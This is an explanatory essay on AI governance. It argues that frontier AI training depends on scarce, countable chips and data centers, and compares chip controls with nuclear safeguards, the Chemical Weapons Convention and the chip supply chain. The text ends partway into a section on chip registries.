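# Computing hardware as the physical basis for a ban on advanced AI

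## The objection that AI is too intangible to ban, and the reply from hardware

Computing hardware is the physical equipment used to build and run artificial intelligence (AI): specialized processors, the networks that join them, and the data centers that power and cool them. It matters to the debate over banning advanced AI because inspectors could more plausibly find and count hardware than any other part of the technology.

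In late 2025, tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, signed a call for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task. Detailed proposals for a ban already exist. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits how much computing work, or compute, anyone may use to train a model.

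A common objection to a treaty banning advanced AI is that it could not work, because AI consists of information, which is easy to copy and hide. The strength of this intangibility objection depends on how much of AI really is information, and judging that requires knowing roughly how developers make a model.

### What it takes to train a model

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Developers start with arbitrary values and run a program that repeatedly adjusts them so that the network gets better at, for example, predicting the next word in an enormous body of text. This process is called training, and running the finished model is called inference. The weights fit in an ordinary computer file, and anyone who has the file has, for most purposes, the model.

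Training and inference are both arithmetic on a vast scale. The unit of account is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. (FLOP/s, with the stroke, is a speed.) For language models a simple rule gives the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Developers cut the training text into word fragments called tokens. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token. About two of these are the multiplication and addition that each weight takes part in when the network makes a prediction, and about four more are needed to work out how to adjust the weights afterwards. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion weights and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.8 × 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP).

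The H100, a data-center chip from Nvidia, can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training, though a large run might get 40 percent of that in practice. At that rate, a single H100 would need some 3,000 years to train Llama 3.1 405B. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, connected so that they can work on one task, would need about 55 days. Because AI chips differ in speed, analysts count them in H100-equivalents, so a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two.

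Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) report in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that the compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months from 2010, a 350-million-fold rise in 13 years. If that pace had continued from the release of Llama 3.1 in July 2024, the largest training runs of late 2026 would use around 10^27 FLOP. This is only a projection. Developers don't publish many of the real figures, and Scher and colleagues could find confident estimates for only some notable models.

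### Three claims in one objection

Marc Andreessen, a venture capital investor, gave the objection its shortest form in an essay that the economics blog Marginal Revolution excerpted in *Marc Andreessen on AI safety and AI for the world* (2023). Plutonium is hard to come by, he wrote, whereas AI is "math and code", the easiest material in the world to obtain. Behind the slogan stand three separate claims, and they need separate answers:

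- Nothing physical exists to count, so no government can verify that another is complying.
- Anyone who holds a finished model can copy it without limit.
- The know-how for building models spreads, and nobody can recall it.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, go furthest in arguing that AI cannot be counted. They consider it a category error to treat AI as a class of weapons that a treaty could count and cap. Within a single day, they argue, one model can produce a legal brief, a phishing campaign and part of a protein design with "no inspectable change in inventory". States compete over chip-hours, weights, engineering talent and electricity, and in their view none of these is "amenable to inspections or ceilings". Dodge and Hochberg disclose in a footnote that the AI model Claude 4.7 largely wrote this part of the article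 and that they edited it. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, reach a similar view by comparing AI with nuclear weapons. They argue that efforts to stop the spread of the bomb were costly but at least somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, and that AI has no equivalent physical bottleneck.

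The claim about copying is the least controversial of the three. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, point out that outsiders can fairly easily notice a state moving reactors, fuel and centrifuges across a border, but very little can stop a model from spreading once its developer has released it openly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that releasing an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download, is irreversible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that users can remove the safeguards on such models relatively easily.

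Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, contrast the finite, geographically concentrated raw materials of nuclear technology with technical knowledge, which people can copy and share indefinitely. Kapoor and Narayanan write that the core techniques of AI are well known and that a rival state can match the frontier within months. Governments have a poor record of restricting such knowledge. In the 1970s, the United States tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. It later put export controls on encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some of this software. Protesters printed the RSA source code on T-shirts. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid the restrictions.

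The claims are much stronger together. Governments cannot punish violations they cannot see. A single violator can hand the result to everyone else, and closing the laboratory afterwards does not erase what its staff have learned. A ban would then bind only those who chose to obey it. Dodge and Hochberg expect this outcome, predicting that American courts would enforce an AI treaty at home while the Chinese leadership would make sure that nobody enforced it in China. But their prediction depends heavily on the claim about counting. If the United States could detect Chinese violations itself, it would not have to rely on Chinese enforcement to know whether China was complying, and it could respond.

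### The reply: frontier training is heavy industry

The reply is that although a finished model is information, making a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, takes thousands of scarce and expensive chips running for weeks or months in large buildings that draw a great deal of power. Scher and colleagues base the practicality of their whole treaty on this need for hardware. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, calls a large training run a "reasonably visible industrial event", one that leaves evidence before the model is complete. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, group AI chips with fissile material and the precursors of chemical weapons, as inputs that states can control when they cannot easily control the end product.

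Verification specialists had turned to hardware some years earlier. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the proceedings of a workshop, explains that efforts to detect misuse between states had concentrated on hardware because software spreads easily and evades monitoring. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) studied how inspectors had verified compliance with three types of nuclear agreement. He concluded that, for AI that depends on thousands of specialized chips, substantial preparation could reduce the foreseeable difficulties to a level that states had already managed with nuclear weapons. This preparation would include developing secure methods for checking what inspected hardware had done.

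Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, unlike data, algorithms and trained models. Later writers repeat their list of properties, and most people now discuss the question in these terms. Sastry and colleagues credit a 2018 work by T. Hwang as among the first to point out the role of compute.

Outsiders can detect the large computing clusters used for advanced AI. In early 2024, an AI supercomputer held tens of thousands of chips and drew up to dozens of megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of American households. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, which would have trained Llama 3.1 405B in about 55 days, draws more than 25 megawatts before counting networking, storage and cooling. The data centers that house such machines can cover several football fields and cost billions of dollars, and their builders need permits and a power connection. Sastry and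 colleagues concede that an owner might hide a data center underground or inside another industrial plant, and that finding one does not reveal which models it contains.

Chips are excludable, meaning that whoever holds one can deny others access to it, if necessary by unplugging it. No one can similarly cut off access to a research paper that thousands of people have already downloaded. A chip that is busy with one user's work also cannot do another's at the same time.

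Compute can be quantified because inspectors can count chips, and each type of chip has a measurable speed, memory and communication bandwidth. Lawmakers already write rules based on compute. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Training Llama 3.1 405B took almost four times that much. The much stricter treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24.

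The fourth property that Sastry and colleagues name is that very few companies can make the hardware. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces about 90 percent of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. This makes chip production a chokepoint, a necessary input with so few suppliers that whoever controls them controls the whole activity. Some later accounts omit this property. Ansari (2026), for instance, lists only the other three in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, perhaps because the market may not stay so concentrated.

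### How much of the objection this answers

Chips can be counted, and several of those who object that AI is too intangible to ban partly concede this. Klyman and Piliero write that compute is one aspect of AI that governments can control. Dodge and Hochberg write that "the chokepoints are real", and they want Washington to deny chips to China as broadly as possible. It is hard to see how an export rule could limit chips to near zero if a treaty could not limit them at all.

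These critics do show that current controls have gaps. Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025 for allegedly misrepresenting the destination of servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. A Reuters review of public tenders found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services, which would not require importing them. Horowitz and Kahn cite the smuggling as evidence that compute is not excludable in the way that plutonium is, and they expect Chinese companies to master the supply chain in time. Both points are serious, but they concern how tightly and for how long states can control a physical good, and have little to do with intangibility. Export controls are also a harsh test of whether states can control hardware, because the exporting state imposes them on an unwilling buyer and has few inspectors in the buyer's country. A treaty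 that both governments had accepted could put inspectors in the data centers.

The objection is partly right, because a chip is far easier to see than the work it does. Counting processors cannot show whether they are being used to write a legal brief or run a phishing campaign. A ban on large training runs doesn't require that distinction, but inspectors would need to tell training from inference and judge how much training has taken place. According to Ansari, current rules rely on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent check. Experts disagree about how soon a better method could exist, or whether it could exist at all. The UN Scientific Advisory Board collected estimates for verification mechanisms built into the hardware, and these ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility. The conclusions of *Verification for International AI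 Governance*, an Oxford report, are more optimistic about verification in general. It finds that states could verify many agreements without speculative advances in technology, some with existing hardware and others only after major investment.

Limits on hardware partly address the spread of know-how, because knowing how to train a model is of little use without the chips to do it. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. That much hardware cost about $500,000 in 2025. Someone who knew every detail of how Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B would need nearly 190 years to repeat the run with 16 H100s. Even reaching the treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP would take about five years.

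However, researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute, which makes a given stock of chips more dangerous. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research as well as hardware. A later paper by Scher, described in MIRI's *Summary* (2026), argues that lasting control over AI capabilities requires restricting machine learning research because that research produces better algorithms. Inspectors would then depend on whistleblowers, interviews and reviews of training code, which brings back much of the difficulty that focusing on chips was supposed to avoid. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that if the world relies mainly on nonproliferation, one breakthrough in cheap training could cause instability.

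Hardware controls are least effective against copying. At two bytes per weight, Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 810 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. About a dozen H100s have enough memory to run a copy, fewer than the 16 that the draft treaty would leave unmonitored. Serving millions of users still takes thousands of chips, so hardware controls would limit how widely someone could deploy a copied model, but a small group with a harmful purpose may need only one copy. Monitoring therefore has to catch a forbidden training run while it is under way. If it finds the run only after someone has copied the model, Daley writes, it "provides information, not a warning". It is already too late to do this for models in circulation, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put open-weight models less than a year behind closed ones.

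## How nuclear and chemical bans control precursors, and how AI chips compare

Nuclear and chemical weapons are hard to find once they have been made. A nuclear warhead fits in a van, and a bottle can hold enough nerve agent to kill a crowd. Inspectors therefore spend much of their time on precursors, the materials and equipment needed to make them. Many proposals for controlling AI through chips copy this approach, mostly from the nuclear case. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. How far those lessons apply depends on whether chips share the features that made uranium and nerve agents controllable.

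### Why inspectors count uranium and plutonium

Natural uranium cannot be used to make a bomb. Only 0.7 percent of it is uranium-235, which can sustain the necessary chain reaction, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain one. Raising the share of uranium-235, called enrichment, is difficult because the two kinds of atom behave almost identically in chemical reactions. Modern plants turn the uranium into a gas and pass it through thousands of fast-spinning centrifuges, each of which raises the share a little by using the slight difference in weight between the atoms.

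A state cannot build a nuclear weapon without weapons-usable uranium or plutonium, however skilled its physicists are. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics*, enrichment is the main barrier to making weapons-usable uranium. Typical power reactors need uranium enriched to between 3.5 and 5 percent. Uranium at 20 percent or above counts as highly enriched, and weapons-grade uranium is usually at 90 percent or more. Reactors create plutonium in their fuel, but a state that wants it for weapons must dissolve the intensely radioactive spent fuel and separate the plutonium chemically.

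The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a body linked to the United Nations, checks that states do not divert these materials to weapons. Countries that have renounced nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty must accept IAEA inspections, called safeguards, on all their nuclear material in peaceful use. Full accounting starts once uranium is pure enough to enrich or make into fuel, so it does not cover mines and ore mills.

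The state declares its material and gives the agency the design of each plant, beginning when it decides to build. Inspectors study the design to work out how somebody could remove material and where to take measurements. The operator keeps an account of everything that enters and leaves, much as a bank does, and inspectors compare this account with what they count, weigh and sample on site. Seals and cameras cover the material between visits. At the end of each period, the inspectors draw up a balance:

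unaccounted material = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

The difference between the nuclear material on record and the material found should be exactly zero in a store of sealed fuel assemblies, but it almost never is in a plant that handles powders and liquids, because every measurement contains some error and material sticks to the pipes. If a plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 percent, its records could be off by 80 kg even if nobody has stolen any.

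Inspectors can judge whether 80 kg matters by comparing it with the IAEA's "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". For plutonium this is 8 kg, so the imaginary plant could lose track of ten bombs' worth. It is 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium and 75 kg of uranium-235 for uranium below 20 percent enrichment, which a bomb-maker would have to enrich further. Significant quantities allow for manufacturing losses, so they are not the same as critical masses, the minimum amounts that can sustain a chain reaction. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, considers the figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium far too high. In *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, it repeats its proposal to cut them by a factor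 of about eight, which would bring plutonium down to roughly 1 kg.

Inspectors also have to arrive in time. The IAEA estimates that a state with everything else ready could turn plutonium metal or highly enriched uranium metal into bomb components in 7 to 10 days. Starting from spent reactor fuel would take one to three months, and starting from low-enriched uranium would take three to twelve months. Inspectors visit the most dangerous material most often, because a state could complete a ten-day conversion between annual visits.

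This accounting does not detect a plant that the state never declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret enrichment program alongside its declared sites. Such discoveries led the IAEA to adopt a model Additional Protocol in 1997, which gives inspectors more information and wider access in the countries that accept it. Even so, the agency promises "credible assurances" rather than certainty.

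Exporting countries control equipment too. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an informal group of these countries, keeps a "trigger list" of reactors, enrichment equipment and similar goods. Members export these goods to a country without nuclear weapons only if it accepts IAEA safeguards. A second list covers dual-use goods, which have both civilian and weapons uses.

### How the chemical ban treats ordinary industry

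The ingredients of chemical weapons are harder to control than those of nuclear weapons, because none are as rare as enriched uranium and factories everywhere handle toxic chemicals for legitimate purposes. The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, therefore made the ban very broad and the routine inspections much narrower.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's ban covers every toxic chemical and precursor unless someone holds it for a permitted purpose, in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the convention, calls this the general purpose criterion in *What is a Chemical Weapon?*. For example, chlorine is on none of the convention's lists, and waterworks use it to disinfect drinking water, but chlorine that an army intends to use as a poison gas is a chemical weapon.

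Inspectors cannot watch every toxic chemical, so the convention directs them with three lists, called schedules. These grade chemicals by their danger and by how much industry needs them. The OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* states that the schedules do not define chemical weapons. Schedule 1 lists chemicals with little or no peaceful use that states have made as weapons or that closely resemble such weapons. Schedule 2 lists chemicals that pose a significant risk and that industry does not make in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 lists chemicals that industry may make in very large quantities, although some have been used as weapons.

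Companies may have to declare chemical plants even if the plants make none of the listed chemicals. The UK government (2016) explains in guidance for companies facing an inspection that these plants are relevant because of their "versatile production capabilities". A plant that makes a harmless organic chemical might be able to switch quickly to making a dangerous one.

The convention almost completely prohibits Schedule 1 chemicals. A country may hold no more than one tonne of them in total, and only for research, medicine or protection against chemical attack. It must make most of this in a single small facility whose reaction vessels hold no more than 100 liters each. The convention controls the other categories mainly through annual thresholds, set out below. These come from the OPCW's verification annex, the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025) and India's national authority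 for the convention, the NACWC.

| Category | Example | A site must declare itself above | Inspectors can visit above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, a nerve agent | 100 g for research or medicine; any amount for protective work | Every declared site |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and to make mustard gas | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes |
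| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, used in plastics and as a weapon in the First World War | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | Aspirin | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes for those with phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

Inspectors at these sites mainly check that the company's declaration is accurate, which leaves a determined government ample opportunity to cheat. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and handed over a declared stockpile, but OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had dropped sarin and chlorine on the town of Ltamenah in 2017. The convention places its tightest controls on sarin, a Schedule 1 chemical, but does not schedule chlorine.

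### A ban without precursor control

Like the chemical ban, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans materials according to their purpose: states may not make or keep germs or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. But with no precursor to control, it has no inspectors, declaration thresholds or other means of verification.

The Soviet Union helped found this treaty and then secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history, with tens of thousands of staff. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Other governments had suspicions but learned the scale of the program only after senior scientists began defecting in 1989. Negotiators spent years on a protocol that would have added inspections. The United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it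 would not catch cheats and would expose American companies' secrets.

Some of this failure was political, but biology made the job much harder. A weapon-maker can start from one vial of bacteria and grow as much as required in the same fermenters that produce vaccines. Because a very small quantity can become a large one in days, there is no equivalent of the 25 kg threshold for uranium-235. Toxins are an exception because they come from living organisms but don't reproduce. Both conventions ban them as weapons. Ricin, a poison from castor beans, is on Schedule 1 of the chemical convention, so a facility that makes more than a little of it must admit inspectors, while no treaty requires this of a facility that grows anthrax.

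Training a frontier model is much more like making highly enriched uranium than like making anthrax. People who call AI too intangible to ban are in effect comparing it to anthrax, and that comparison is fair for a finished model.

### Five tests for a precursor

These cases suggest that a precursor is useful for enforcing a ban if it is scarce, countable, detectable, separable from innocent use, and necessary for making the banned thing. Fissile material does well on all five criteria, germs do badly on most, and AI chips do well on some but not others.

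Chips are necessary for frontier training today, and nobody has found a substitute, but a ban based on them has the weakness that the number required keeps changing. The IAEA, by contrast, has used the figure of 25 kg of uranium-235 since at least 1980, when it appeared in the agency's first safeguards glossary, according to Ed Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists (quoted in Moore 2025, *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*). Critics may think that figure eight times too high, but physics sets a minimum. No minimum is known for AI, and better training methods keep reducing the compute that a given capability requires. A chip threshold would also miss systems that need little compute, and Sastry and colleagues note that some specialized ones, including military systems, could be dangerous.

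For now, scarcity seems to be the main advantage of chips over nuclear and chemical precursors as a point of control. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. Cost is also a barrier. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) took about 10,000 times as much training compute as its GPT-2 (2019). Belfield considers another 10,000-fold increase possible by 2030, to 2 × 10^29 FLOP. The data center for such a run would need tens of millions of H100-equivalents and 5 gigawatts of power, as much as the largest nuclear power stations produce, and would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. No university, start-up or terrorist group could build this, but a rich government could, and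 a treaty most needs to bind governments.

Chips are easier to count than plutonium, which can only be measured with some error and can stick to pipes. Chips are separate objects that can carry serial numbers, so an inspector who finds 19,990 where the books list 20,000 knows that ten are missing. Inspectors would still have to guard against the concealment methods on the IAEA's list, which include swapping real items for dummies and borrowing material from another site during an inspection. Both would work with chips if nobody checked the serial numbers and the chips themselves.

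Individual chips are harder to detect than nuclear material. Uranium and plutonium emit radiation, which inspectors can use to work out what a sealed container holds and border guards can look for at ports. Sastry and colleagues concede that chips emit no such radiation, so they are much easier to smuggle, and the technical methods for monitoring uranium don't work on them.

Chips also carry no lasting trace of past misuse. At a weapons plant converted to civilian production, chemical inspectors may take samples from any area and test them for a banned agent, its by-products and the substances it breaks down into. The IAEA takes environmental samples for a similar purpose. A chip that has just finished an illegal training run looks the same as one that has been answering customers' questions, and its owner can delete the records. Outsiders can detect the large buildings that frontier training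 requires, but this works only for chips gathered in one place.

AI chips do worst on the last test, because having them is not in itself a sign of a banned use. Hardly any civilian business needs uranium enriched to 90 percent, and most reactors need nothing above 5 percent, so an inspector who finds highly enriched uranium in an unexpected place has good grounds for suspicion. A warehouse with 20,000 AI chips probably belongs to a cloud computing business. The same chips can train a banned model, screen drug candidates or run a customer service line, sometimes all in one week. Nearly all use of these chips is legal, and much of it is very profitable.

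AI chips therefore have more in common with the chemicals on Schedules 2 and 3, or with the versatile plants that make unlisted organic chemicals, than with plutonium. The chemical comparison is often more useful for designing a treaty, although nuclear comparisons dominate the debate. Companies declare the chemicals they hold above a certain amount, and inspectors visit the larger sites rather than trying to account for every liter of solvent. Small users are exempt from both. India's NACWC notes that the inspection thresholds are generally ten times the declaration thresholds, so many declared plants are not subject to inspection.

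The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sorts training runs into similar tiers, and its allowance of 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites works like the chemical convention's 100-gram limit for research laboratories. But the chemical convention still bans a laboratory from making even one gram of sarin as a weapon. An AI treaty could likewise ban superintelligence itself and use hardware thresholds only to decide where inspectors go. Training a dangerous model on a small cluster would then still be illegal, though it might go undetected.

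The chemical comparison makes an AI ban look easier than it would be in one respect. When the chemical convention came into force, the big chemical companies were not selling nerve agents and had little to lose from a ban on them. American manufacturers even lobbied for it. The largest AI companies exist to train frontier models, so a ban would hit their main business. A regulator can write rules that separate legal from illegal uses of a chip, but the firms with the most chips would often be the ones that most wanted to train the banned models.

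### Is training like enrichment?

Sastry and colleagues compare the supply chains for uranium and AI chips in an appendix. Miners dig up uranium ore, mills turn it into a concentrate called yellowcake, and enrichment plants turn this into either reactor fuel or bomb material. In AI, factories turn raw materials into chips, and developers use the chips to train either a harmless model or a dangerous one. Both chains are long, expensive and open to monitoring at several points. Quality can also be measured in both, by the percentage of uranium-235 for uranium and by operations per watt, for example, for chips.

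Sastry and colleagues correct the comparison themselves in a footnote. Chips do the processing, so a chip resembles a centrifuge rather than the material being enriched, and a data center full of chips resembles an enrichment plant. The material being processed is data, which is neither scarce nor easy to control.

Nuclear controls offer two separate chances to catch a cheating state, because inspectors track uranium and exporting countries watch centrifuges. A state that hides a centrifuge plant still has to supply it with uranium, which may leave a gap in the accounts. AI inspectors would have no such second check, because a hidden data center could train on text its owner had downloaded years earlier without leaving a gap in any accounts. The best nuclear precedent for chip control is therefore the suppliers' trigger list, not the IAEA's material accounting.

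Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, which is very close to a trigger list. Only countries that complied with the safeguards of a new international AI agency could import state-of-the-art chips. The proposal is attractive because it would give countries that want the chips a reason to accept inspection.

Thinking of chips as centrifuges also gives a better idea of how fast a cheat could move. Nuclear analysts speak of breakout time, the minimum time in which a state could enrich enough uranium for one bomb with the centrifuges it has. The equivalent for AI is simple to work out:

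breakout time = training limit ÷ (number of chips × usable speed of each chip)

An H100 has a usable speed of about 4 × 10^14 operations a second. At that speed, the 16 H100s that the draft treaty allows would need five years to reach the treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP, a thousand would need 29 days, and a cluster of 20,000 would need about 35 hours.

No fixed number of chips can therefore serve as a significant quantity, because a small cluster can do the same work as a large one by running for longer. Inspectors also could not rely on occasional visits to large clusters. Occasional visits are enough for low-enriched uranium because it takes at least three months to turn into a bomb, but inspectors would need some way to monitor computing work continuously.

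The risk is lower if only training runs well above the limit are dangerous. A run of 10^27 FLOP, roughly the size the largest runs would reach in late 2026 if past growth continued, would take the same 20,000 chips four years. Scher and colleagues set their limit low, perhaps partly for this reason, so a developer who crossed it would usually still be far from the most capable models.

Chips also differ from uranium because using them does not consume them. A bomb consumes its fissile material. The IAEA can end safeguards on material that an operator has consumed, or diluted so much that nobody could practically recover it. A chip that has trained one model can train another, and its owner could switch it from permitted to prohibited work even after years of use. Inspectors would therefore have to monitor it until it wore out or somebody destroyed it. However, a chip stays where its owner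 put it, so inspectors can return and count it again. They cannot do this with phosgene once a manufacturer has used it to make mattress foam.

The largest difference is that a dangerous AI model, once trained, can be copied for almost nothing, while an enrichment plant must repeat all its work to make enough uranium for a second bomb. Sastry and colleagues see no obvious nuclear parallel to the release of a model's weights. Someone who obtains the weights already has the finished product. Nuclear weapon designs have leaked repeatedly, but the recipients often still couldn't build a bomb because they lacked the material.

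AI chips can be compared to centrifuges, except that their product never runs out. A single failure would therefore do much more damage to an AI ban than to nuclear safeguards, which have survived several. North Korea built its arsenal partly through illicit trading networks, yet the safeguards still restrain most other countries.

### Doubts about the nuclear model

Soon after OpenAI suggested an international agency for AI like the IAEA, the nonproliferation specialist Ian Stewart objected to the nuclear model on political grounds. In *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence* (2023), he argued that everyone understood how nuclear weapons could destroy the world, but nobody had yet established a credible way that AI could. In his view, states act together only after they agree that a threat is real and what it is. Sastry and colleagues report that he also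 argued that nuclear controls grew up over decades in response to crises and ended up as a patchwork. The history of the Additional Protocol supports him, because the IAEA asked for wider powers only after it had missed a secret program.

Sastry and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from the same history. They argue that because released weights cannot be recalled, governments should have controls in place before dangerous models are widely available, rather than wait for a crisis to prompt them. Belfield accepts that a full regime could take decades but thinks governments can build it in small steps, starting with domestic rules. Neither reply really answers Stewart, who doubts that states will agree to a ban. He may be right that governments will not act in time, and a good technical case for controlling chips does little to change that. The nuclear record is more encouraging on whether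 states could enforce a ban once they agreed to one, which the intangibility objection denies.

In 1946, under the Baruch Plan, the United States offered to place atomic energy under an international authority. According to a 2025 study by Boudreaux and colleagues that Hatz discusses, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Boudreaux and colleagues think the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only later, once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. If the countries that already dominate chipmaking design a chip agreement, other countries could likewise see it as an attempt to make that dominance permanent.

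A broader objection is that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, while nuclear weapons are a narrow class of arms. Horowitz and Kahn think this difference is so basic that the nuclear framework distracts from practical rules for particular sectors. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful without being close. It is useful to learn that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI, or that governments once seriously considered handing the most powerful technology of their day to an international body. This is a reasonable defense of studying nuclear history, but it does little to support any particular proposal that copies nuclear institutions. Such a proposal has to show that the features it depends on carry over to AI.

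Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, makes an extreme version of the complaint about generality in *Rethinking AI Governance* (2024). He argues that "AI" is only a label for the current uses of a worldwide system of devices, networks, data and software that has been developing since the 1940s. In his view, no clear line separates AI from the rest of computing, so anyone who wants to govern AI must in practice govern semiconductors, cloud providers, data, software and the internet. Mueller expects such attempts either to fail or to require an extraordinary concentration of power. If he is right, the chips in a data center are no different in kind from other computers, and a ban that depends on them would in effect ban unsupervised computing.

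There are two good replies. The first is that regulators can draw a workable boundary without a sharp natural one. Granite and seawater contain uranium, and the IAEA ignores both. It begins full accounting at a level of purity that officials chose for convenience. Nerve agents are made with ordinary organic chemistry, but the Chemical Weapons Convention does not regulate all of chemistry.

The other reply is that AI hardware is already largely separate from ordinary computing hardware. Sastry and colleagues advise governments to control only high-end chips made for AI work in data centers, and to leave small-scale and non-AI computing alone. A laptop and an H100 are both computers, but a laptop owner has no realistic prospect of training a frontier model. Sastry and colleagues share Mueller's concern about concentrated power and give it as one reason to keep the controls narrow.

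But this narrow scope may not last. Sastry and colleagues admit that if controls stay confined to AI chips, uncontrolled hardware will become capable of a growing number of risky things. They propose using the time gained to build defenses. That is a less adequate answer for supporters of a permanent ban, who would have to keep lowering the threshold, and each reduction would affect more ordinary computers and users. The draft treaty's allowance of 16 H100-equivalents still leaves nearly all private individuals and most small businesses unaffected. An allowance a hundred times smaller would not cover even one H100, and Mueller's description of the policy would then be hard to dispute.

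## Tracking AI chips from factory to owner

A treaty on advanced AI would have to track new AI chips from the factory and find chips sold years ago. Tracking new chips is much easier, because nearly all of them pass through the same few companies on their way to market. The United States has tried since 2022 to keep its best chips out of China, and its record is the best available evidence of how well governments can deny chips to a determined buyer.

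### From silicon to server

The supply chain starts in the Netherlands, where ASML builds machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The light's wavelength is 13.5 nanometers, less than a tenth of that used by the previous generation of machines, so it can print much finer lines. ASML is the only company that makes EUV machines, and the Dutch government has never let it sell one to China.

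TSMC uses these machines to make the processors that Nvidia, Google and other companies design. Its fabrication plants, or fabs, build dozens of layers of circuitry on a disk of silicon and cut the disk into pieces called dies. According to *AI Chip Components*, a database from the research group Epoch AI, TSMC has the vast majority of the world's capacity at 3 and 5 nanometers, the manufacturing generations that leading AI chips use.

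A die cannot train a large model on its own. It has to fetch billions of weights from memory over and over, and ordinary memory is too slow, so the manufacturer mounts the die beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on a shared base. TSMC calls its method CoWoS and controls essentially all the capacity for it. Only three firms make HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. Epoch AI found that memory's share of the cost of an AI chip's components had risen from 52 to 63 percent by the end of 2025, while the processor die's share stayed at 13 or 14 percent.

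Memory and packaging plants are probably better places to count AI chips than the fabs. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90 percent of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2025, by value, but only about 12 percent of its advanced dies. An inspector in a fab would have to separate AI dies from phone and laptop processors, while nearly everything on a CoWoS line is an AI chip.

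Server makers such as Supermicro then build the chips into servers and ship them to data centers. Chips start to go missing at this stage, where more companies handle them. Nvidia often sells to a server maker or distributor rather than to the company that will run the chips. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its ownership estimates, most smuggled chips seem to have passed through server makers or smaller cloud companies in Asia.

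### How a registry would work

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI hardware by international agreement. Seven include a registry of chip locations, and six would track production.

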